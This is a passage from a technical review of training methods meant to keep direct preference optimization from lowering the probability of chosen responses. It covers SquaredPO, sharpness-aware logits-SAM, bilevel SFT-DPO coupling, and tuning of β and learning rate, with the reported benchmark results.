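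loss = −log σ(β f′(t⁺) − β f′(t⁻))

Here t⁺ and t⁻ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. The slope of t log t is log t + 1. The two 1s cancel, which leaves the DPO loss.

Pipano and colleagues set two conditions on f. First, its slope must go to minus infinity as t approaches 0. Otherwise, the best model may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the step that turns rewards into probabilities fails. Second, f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above. If the minimum were below 1, the penalty on the responses in the data would be smallest after they had lost probability. They prove that this second condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient. The f used in an earlier loss, χPO, has its minimum at 0.57, so χPO should resist displacement better than DPO but not prevent it fully.

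Their own choice is f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at 1. It gives the SquaredPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β[Δ⁺/t⁺ − Δ⁻/t⁻])

This looks like DPO with a separate β for each response, equal to β/t. If a chosen response becomes half as likely, its β doubles, and Pipano and colleagues expect this to raise the response's probability again.

The formula has three other consequences, which are easy to see with β at 0.01, the value in their experiments:

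- **The pushes fade early.** If the chosen response stays level and the rejected one loses 4.5 units, the quantity inside the sigmoid is already about 4. DPO would need a gap of about 400 units to get there.
- **The chosen response gains little.** The term Δ⁺/t⁺ peaks when the response is 2.7 times as likely as at the start. Beyond that point, making it likelier raises the loss, so SquaredPO gives the model no reason to memorise chosen responses.
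- **Both responses can still fall.** If the chosen response loses 5 units and the rejected one loses 6, the quantity inside the sigmoid is about 17 and the loss is almost zero, although the chosen response is now 150 times less likely.

The last example shows why a minimum at 1 isn't enough. The β/t factor strengthens the push on both responses, and more so on the one that has fallen further.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model.

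| Passes | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse, but its win rate of 51% is barely an improvement on the starting model. It may be stable partly because it changes the model less. DPO's best result, after one pass, was slightly higher than any of SquaredPO's, though Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO. After one pass, the methods scored almost the same on two general benchmarks.

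The chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO and without the most extreme falls. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 4.2% kept falling in each of the next three passes under SquaredPO, compared with 99.6% under DPO. The DPO figure depends heavily on the setting. With a small Qwen2 model and UltraFeedback, it was 35.6%, compared with 1.6% under SquaredPO. None of these experiments tested for hallucination.

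When SquaredPO is implemented in code, the β/t factor can overflow because it grows exponentially as a response loses probability. Pipano and colleagues therefore cap it once the response has lost 50 units.

### Sharpness-aware training

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* keeps the DPO loss but changes the training step. Sharpness-aware minimization first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. It calculates the gradient there, then applies it to the original weights. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

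The usual version nearly doubles the cost of training. The paper's version, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output matrix W, which turns hidden vectors into logits:

W′ = W + ρ ∇loss/|∇loss|

The gradient in this formula is taken with respect to W, and ρ sets the distance. The method adds little computation because W holds only 1.8% of the trainable weights in Mistral-7B. With Pythia-2.8B, training took 2% to 3% longer.

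The sharpness-aware step is relevant to squeezing because steps against a rejected response make the residual, or prediction error, grow fastest where the loss curves sharply. If the curvature in some direction is k, an ordinary step of size s multiplies that part of the residual by 1 + sk. With the right sign for ρ, the sharpness-aware step multiplies it by 1 + s(k − rk²), where r depends on ρ, so it slows growth most where growth is fastest. With s at 0.1 and r at 0.4, growth drops from 5% to 4% in a direction of curvature 0.5, but only from 0.50% to 0.49% at a curvature of 0.05.

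This analysis treats each push separately and holds the network's vectors fixed, so it leaves out the cause of displacement that Razin and colleagues identified. The paper also reports how probabilities changed during real training of GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. In both models, sharpness-aware training raised the probability of the chosen responses, slowed the decline in the probability of the rejected ones, and kept the model's most likely response from becoming more probable.

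The gains in answer quality were modest but consistent. For Mistral-7B, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 19.0% to 23.1%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 5.49 to 5.79. The distance ρ needs tuning, since with Pythia on Anthropic-HH, setting ρ to 0.0001 raised the win rate against the SFT model from 70.5% to 72.3%, while setting it to 0.01 lowered the win rate to 65.5%.

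The paper also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT.

| Training | Refusals, training requests | Refusals, held-out requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on the half of the pairs kept by a CHES filter | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| CHES filter and logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The held-out set has only about 65 requests, so logits-SAM's gain over DPO on it is just three refusals. Combining logits-SAM with the filter gave a larger improvement, which suggests that better pairs and a better training step can work together. The paper did not test factual accuracy.

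### Coupling SFT and DPO

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of DPO's instability to its starting point. If SFT leaves the model with a wrong answer as its most likely output, DPO can strengthen that answer. The paper therefore combines SFT and DPO in a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is constrained by the solution of another.

The method splits the weights into two groups. The model's original weights, φ, preserve its general abilities. A small set of added weights, θ, learns the preferences. For any θ, φ should come close to minimising the SFT loss on good responses. The combined loss is:

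loss = DPO loss + λ[SFT loss(θ, φ) − best SFT loss(θ)] + γ max(0, |g⁻| − |g⁺|)

Here g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to θ. Finding the best SFT loss exactly would take a full training run at every step, so Jian and colleagues estimate it by copying φ, taking one SFT step on the copy and using the copy's loss. They then update both θ and φ.

The bracket has the same gradient for φ as a plain likelihood term with weight λ. Its two parts nearly cancel for θ, because the copy is only one step away. So in practice the method is close to adding an SFT term that acts mainly on the original weights, and it has the same risk of memorising chosen responses.

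The last term shortens the rejected response's gradient when it is longer than the chosen response's. By the paper's own inequalities, this protects the chosen response, because a pair's own update can't make that response less likely if its gradient is at least as long as the rejected one's. The paper instead describes the term as a safeguard against rejected responses becoming more likely. Changing γ had little effect on the results.

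Jian and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes close to addressing false answers. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and trained it with five correct responses as chosen and five wrong ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely response. DPO made the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but it also made the omitted response more likely. They don't establish whether the omitted response was wrong.

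On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, the method scored highest:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 5.1% |
| SFT | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| SFT, then bilevel method | 49.3% | 54.4% |

The comparison with DPO is confounded by learning rate, which was 0.000003 for DPO and 0.00001 for the bilevel method. On UltraFeedback, where both used the same learning rate, the bilevel method raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 50.5% to 55.3% according to one judge and from 48.1% to 51.0% according to another. These experiments did not measure hallucination either.

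### Fewer passes, a lower learning rate and a different β

Much of the advantage of these methods appears only when training runs longer than it needs to. In the ten-pass test, a model trained with ordinary DPO for one pass made 1,630 confident errors, only 71 more than a model trained with the cap for eight passes, and the two were equally accurate. In Pipano and colleagues' experiment, one pass of DPO also did at least as well as any number of passes of SquaredPO. A developer with enough pairs to train for a single pass may therefore gain little from a new loss. The cap is more useful for small datasets that need several passes.

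The learning rate scales every step, so at a fixed number of steps a lower rate keeps the model closer to its start. Lowering the rate doesn't change the balance between the chosen and rejected responses, and a longer run can undo the benefit. Huang and colleagues used 0.000005 in the runs for which they give a rate. That is ten times the rate in the logits-SAM and SquaredPO experiments with models of similar size, and they did not try lower rates. Part of what the cap prevented may therefore have come from the high learning rate.

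Results from the refusal experiment hint that the learning rate can make a large difference. In the logits-SAM paper, DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 77.0%. Razin and colleagues, who chose the highest stable learning rate, saw the refusal rate fall to 54.8%. Other settings may also have differed, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

A larger β leaves the degenerate optima of the loss in place, but its push fades at a smaller gap, so a run that stops long before reaching them can still benefit. Huang and colleagues repeated their one-pass comparison of β values with the cap:

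| β | Gap at a margin of 3.8 | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76 | 1,701 | 1,599 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 1,630 | 1,591 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1,595 | 1,593 |

With β at 0.2, ordinary DPO did as well as the cap, so a developer can get that result by changing one number, at least in a short run. The SquaredPO experiments used a much lower β of 0.01. At that value, DPO's push to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses fades only after the gap reaches hundreds of units, which may have contributed to DPO's collapse over four passes. A run with β at 0.1 would show how much of SquaredPO's advantage remains.

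Dropping the reference model is riskier. SimPO, a loss without one, scores each response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one by at least a set amount. It doesn't stop the lead from growing past that amount. In Huang and colleagues' tests, SimPO left 1,687 confident errors and an accuracy of 45.4% after one pass, compared with 1,641 and 47.1% for DPO.

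A sensible first experiment is to run ordinary DPO for one pass, with β at 0.1 and 0.2 and two learning rates, and save checkpoints. If confident errors still rise, the developer can add a fixed cap or logits-SAM to the best of these runs. Any limit can appear to help just by preventing the model from learning, so the comparison should use checkpoints with similar win rates against the starting model. If the capped run makes fewer confident errors than an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary run with the same win rate, the cap helps more than stopping training early would.
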